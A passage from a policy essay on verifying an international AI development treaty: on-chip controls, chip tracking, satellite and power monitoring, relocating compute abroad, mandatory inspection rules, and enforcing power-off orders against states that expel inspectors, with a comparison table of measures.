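Some of the technology for on-chip controls already exists. Intel sells processors with features that a customer can unlock by licence, and the H100 has built-in keys and starts only with signed software. But these features were not designed to withstand a state that has the chips in its own laboratory. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that widespread deployment would take four more years. Counting from April 2026, widespread deployment would come in late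 2031 at the earliest. Scher and colleagues think existing chips could be retrofitted in one to two years if somebody is already tracking the chips.

A cruder version could be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links can carry answers to customers but not the much larger exchanges of data that training requires. A single group would need about 226 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. This limit would remain even if the monitoring failed, at least until somebody rewired the hall. However, the limit may not hold as training methods improve. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, at ordinary internet speeds.

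### Evidence and chips outside the host's control

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Satellites might also detect from waste heat whether a large site is running at all, which would be useful if a host expelled the inspectors and claimed to have switched everything off. But if the host kept a tenth of the example site running, those 10,000 chips could still perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

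Records from the chip supply chain can show how many chips a host should have. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

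The supply chain also gives other states some leverage. Chips typically become outdated within a few years, so a host that expelled the inspectors and lost its foreign suppliers would fall behind. But that pressure would build over years, while a forbidden run might take hours. The pressure would also be weaker against China, which has an emerging chip industry.

Power meters outside the site's fence would be harder for the operator to reach, but they would usually still be on the host's territory. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power measurements alone only weakly limit how much computation a host could hide.

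A bolder option is to move the chips abroad. Scher and colleagues mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. The owner would keep using the chips remotely, as companies already do when they rent cloud computing, but it could no longer order the inspectors out because another government would control the building.

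Many governments would see this as a loss of sovereignty. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that many countries already worry about relying on data centers abroad, and that India and the European Commission promote domestic ones partly for this reason. The owner would also have to trust the third country with its models and customers' data. That country might give in to pressure from a rival, or seize the chips for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

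Many states already depend on foreigners for computing. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. This dependence makes relocation easier to imagine for smaller states. It is much less relevant to the United States and China, which have large data centers of their own and would be the most important parties to an agreement.

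Moving only the cluster that re-runs sampled work would be a smaller concession. The host could not cut the cluster's power or delay its verdicts, so it would have fewer ways to interfere quietly. But it would have to send secret data abroad for every check, and it could still end the checks by sending nothing.

### Rules fixed in advance

A treaty can at least remove the excuse that the monitoring was voluntary, which Iran could use for the 27 cameras removed in 2022. If an AI agreement made every tap, camera and meter mandatory, a host that removed any of them would be in breach. A legal duty would still not guarantee access, as Iran's later refusals showed.

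A mandatory device also needs a repair deadline, which the IAEA's model safeguards agreement does not set for power or data links. An AI agreement could require the host to report a failure within an hour, admit technicians at once and shut down the chips if the monitoring was not working again by a fixed time. Scher and colleagues suggest in their draft that inspection teams should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. The example site could perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so technicians would have to live closer to the site, or the chips would have to stop while the technicians traveled.

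Hosts could object that a deadline punishes them for faults in equipment they don't own, like the one the IAEA suspected at Chornobyl in June 2022. An agreement could make the host responsible for electricity, the data line and access, and the inspector responsible for spare parts and repairs. The chips would stop in either case, but the inspector would compensate the host if the inspector's device had failed.

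Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement presume a host has broken the rules if it refuses access. The inspector would then have to prove only the refusal. But an innocent host may also refuse, and if its refusal counted as the "credible evidence" that the draft treaty requires for military strikes, a visa dispute could become grounds for an attack. A safer presumption would trigger only penalties that other states can reverse, such as a halt in chip deliveries until the inspectors return.

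States would have to agree on those penalties beforehand to avoid the years of delay in the North Korean and Iranian cases. A penalty deters only if the host still has something to lose when it refuses. The threat of losing access to new chips could deter a host, since the draft treaty presumes that sales to members will be approved and sales to outsiders denied.

A fast response matters because some consequences may be permanent. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classes a state's refusal of verification as reversible, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even if the state deleted the model, it might be unable to prove that no copies remained. Sanctions imposed a year later might persuade a host to readmit inspectors, but they would not undo any training completed in the meantime.

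The draft treaty is also designed to slow withdrawal. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they could readily find in past treaties. They acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and kept building weapons despite sanctions. A state that has decided to race ahead is unlikely to give up or disable its clusters during the notice period.

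#### Who enforces a power-off order?

The draft addresses failed monitoring most directly by requiring the host to power off any chips that the technical body cannot adequately verify, and to let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is a legal version of fail-closed computing, and it needs no new hardware. Barnett also describes states powering off or disconnecting their chips in front of rival inspectors as a last resort, but warns that they would lose the economic benefits of running existing models.

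Koopmanschap and Barten expect a complete shutdown to remain reliable when other checks fail, because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point. But the operator answers to the host government, so their power-off rule depends on questions of sovereignty that they leave outside their analysis. The rule suits a host that accepts the agreement and is waiting for a technical problem to be solved. A host that has just expelled the inspectors can ignore the order to shut down, and no inspectors will be there to confirm whether the chips are off.

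The remaining methods would have to work from outside. If the chips needed licences to run and the host had not bypassed that requirement, letting the licences expire could enforce the order without anyone on site. Satellite images might show that a large site was still running. After that, other states would have only sanctions or force. The draft lets a single state act first and the council review it afterwards, so enforcement could fall to whichever government was willing to sabotage or bomb the data center. Such a threat is hard to believe against the United States or China because both have nuclear weapons. Force can also end any remaining monitoring, as it did in Iran in June 2025.

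| Measure | Accident | Covert cheating | Open denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries, storage and a second link | Helps until the battery or storage runs out | Helps against short staged outages | Does not help |
| Hashes sent abroad continuously | Protects the hashes already sent | Helps, because the host cannot rewrite old records | Preserves the past but cannot show what happens next |
| Expiring chip licences | Limits unmonitored computing, but a long outage stops an honest site | Helps by limiting each staged gap | Helps for as long as the host cannot unlock the chips |
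| Satellites and chip records | May show whether a large site was running | Helps to find large sites and missing chips | Helps to detect continued operation, but cannot stop it |
| Chips in a third country | Depends on that country's power and data links | Helps if that country guards the chips well | Helps if that country refuses to hand them over |
| Checking cluster in a third country | Protects the cluster from failures at the host's site | Helps against quiet interference with verdicts | Does not help, because the host can stop sending data |
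| Mandatory equipment, deadlines and fixed penalties | Encourages quick repairs, but may punish an honest host | Helps by making staged faults more costly | Helps only if other states impose the penalties |
| Power-off rule | Limits unmonitored computing if the host obeys promptly | Helps if the technical body acts in time | Does not help unless somebody can enforce it |
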